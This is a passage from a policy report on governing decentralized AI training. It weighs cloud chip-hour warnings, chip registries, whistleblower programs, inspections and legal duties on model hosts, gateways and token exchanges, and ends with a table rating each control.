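Cloud companies already keep usage records, and the revoked Executive Order 14110 would have added identity checks for foreign customers. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly to stop developers from splitting runs across several companies.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP equals about 7 million chip-hours. A Covenant-72B peer with eight B200s used the equivalent of about 39,000 H100-hours in three months, or 0.6% of the threshold, so a warning set at 5% or even 1% would not have been triggered. Chip-hour warnings are better suited to a company that rents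 most of its capacity from one supplier.

Cloud companies can also look for signs of AI training in power use and network traffic. In tests with cooperative users, software recognized it with 95% accuracy, but accuracy falls when a training run spans several companies.

Restricting network equipment has become less useful. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comments, would limit chips to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside an approved group. That is 8 gigabits per second, more than Streaming DiLoCo needed in simulations. A much lower limit would disrupt ordinary uses of the chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could instead consider the links inside a server and the speed of its memory. These still matter because low-communication methods reduce data transfer only between peers, and the chips within each peer continue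 to exchange data constantly.

### Employees, financial records and inspectors

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of checks with which countries could verify an AI agreement, each meant to work even if the others fail:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
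- national intelligence work

The system was designed for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Its designers expect inspections and satellite images to be less effective when a developer spreads a run over many small clusters, but think whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory could still work.

Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

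1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

For a team of 20 it would be only 18%, and probably less if the leader had chosen loyal people. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these teams further, though technicians would still have to install and repair the machines. They recommend anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot easily silence them.

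The United States had no federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discussed proposals for it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but not employees who report a danger that is still legal. In an open network, most contributors have no employer who could retaliate against them, and the run is public. The most valuable reports would come from the coordinating team, for example about a false compute figure or a backdoor the team had decided to ignore.

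Financial records provide another check. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hidden network of 1,000 such sites would need about $500 million in chips. Auditors could look for purchases that do not fit a company's stated business. Baker and colleagues count audits only as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

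Inspectors can visit data centers without new technology. Under the treaty, they would at first have continuous access to large sites, and the United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Visits are practical for a company with ten campuses, but in a network with hundreds of owners in many countries, each visit would cover only a tiny part of the training run, and the owner might have left the network before the inspector arrived.

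### Duties on intermediaries

Lawmakers could place legal duties on the ordinary companies that decentralized projects use to distribute models, reach customers and turn tokens into money. These controls would not depend on finding chips.

*Hosts of model weights* could refuse to distribute a model until its provider publishes safety tests, and could remove a model found to contain a backdoor. Removal works best before copies spread. Hosts that feared penalties might also remove harmless research models.

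*Gateway operators* could identify their heaviest users and keep records for investigators. Chutes cannot read prompts in its end-to-end encrypted mode, but it decides which software may run in the protected area of each machine. A law could require this software to filter the most dangerous requests, and Chutes would still not see what customers wrote. A public mesh such as Mesh LLM has no gateway operator to regulate.

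*Application builders* are usually identifiable and have customers and something to lose. If a medical chatbot must pass tests before release, its builder has to meet that requirement regardless of who runs the underlying model. Such rules do not affect people who use the model directly.

*Token exchanges* in the United States and Europe already have to identify customers under money-laundering laws. A government could forbid them to trade the token of a network that ignored its legal duties. The Tornado Cash sanctions suggest that this could have a large but incomplete effect. A ban would also be hard to limit to one training project. Bittensor's contributors can convert a subnet's token into TAO before they go to an exchange, so a government might have to block TAO, which every other subnet also uses.

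Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research that endangers verification. Low-communication training would be an obvious candidate, but its main methods are already public, so a ban could only slow further improvements. It would also stop research that companies use to keep training runs going when chips fail.

### Preparing for capabilities that spread

All of these controls mainly delay the spread of AI capabilities. Baker and colleagues consider it unrealistic to keep any fixed level of capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms improve. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defenses before others can build equivalent ones.

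A rough calculation suggests how much time there might be. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the largest decentralized runs grow fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, the time t until a network can match Grok 4 follows from

(5 × 3)^t = 1,000
t = ln 1,000 / ln 15 ≈ 2.6 years

Counting from March 2026, that would be late 2028. The real date could well be later, because the estimate leaves out the extra losses of decentralized training and assumes that networks get the best algorithms as soon as companies do.

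Kryś and colleagues, like other researchers, therefore call for more work on society's resilience. This could include fixing software flaws before attackers find them and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a dangerous model still lacks the means to do harm. These measures protect people whether the model came from a company or a network, or was stolen.

### Would governing AI compute mean governing all computing?

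Mueller, the sceptic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute governance would require total control over computing, and that such control is unrealistic at best. On this view, each gap in the controls leads to a more intrusive rule. A limit on data centers is followed by a limit on small clusters, then a registry of servers, and eventually monitoring of personal computers.

The treaty draft's history gives this argument some support. Its limit was only 16 chips, and within months its designers had to add memory to the limit to keep developers from avoiding it. The argument is also right about small models. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP, the European indicator for a general-purpose model, in about ten weeks, so a rule against such runs would have to cover a great many chip owners.

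At larger scales the argument is much weaker, because training a leading model takes hardware that most computing does not use. Few factories can make the chips, and their fast memory accounts for almost half the price of the most advanced ones, according to Kryś and colleagues. A government can track these chips without monitoring ordinary laptops and web servers. Even 22,000 B200s spread across 2,700 owners would be a large purchase of a specialized product from one manufacturer.

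This reply depends on two conditions that may not last. Chip manufacturing has to stay concentrated, but China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Gaming cards also have to remain a poor substitute for data-center chips. At Pluralis-8B's speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take more than 130,000 machines, far more than any AI training network has attracted. If a network did attract that many, regulators would have to either track consumer hardware or accept that they could not control such runs through chips.

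### Controls by target

The assessments in this table assume that governments adopt and enforce each control. Most have not done so.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | Company's multi-site run | Permissionless training network | Network serving open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force, with looser limits on some chips for China | Strong in restricted countries, none elsewhere | Limit where suitable contributors can be found | Weak, since a few servers are enough |
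| Chip registry | Proposed | Strong | Strong for servers if small owners are included; misses gaming cards | The same |
| Location checks | Pending in Congress for exported chips | Find smuggled chips only | Find smuggled chips only | Find smuggled chips only |
| Meters and off switches in chips | Need research | Strong once most chips have them | Strong if the authority can identify the chips | The same |
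| Cluster registration by speed and memory | Treaty proposal | Strong | Covers peers like Covenant-72B's; misses smaller machines | Covers servers with the largest models; misses compressed versions |
| Cloud customer checks | Billing records exist; US order on identity checks revoked | Strong for rented chips | Weak, since each peer's share is small | Weak |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
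| Whistleblower rewards | Proposed | Strong, since many employees know | Useful mainly within the coordinating team | Useful mainly within a gateway company |
| On-site inspection | Feasible; no AI treaty provides for it | Strong | Slow and expensive | Slow and expensive |
| Duties on weight hosts | Proposal | Little effect if the company keeps its weights | Moderate before release, weak afterwards | Weak once copies have spread |
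| Duties on gateways | Proposal | Little effect | None during training | Strong for marketplaces, none for a public mesh |
| Duties on token exchanges | Identity checks exist; no AI duties | None | Moderate if contributors work for tokens | Moderate if machine owners work for tokens |
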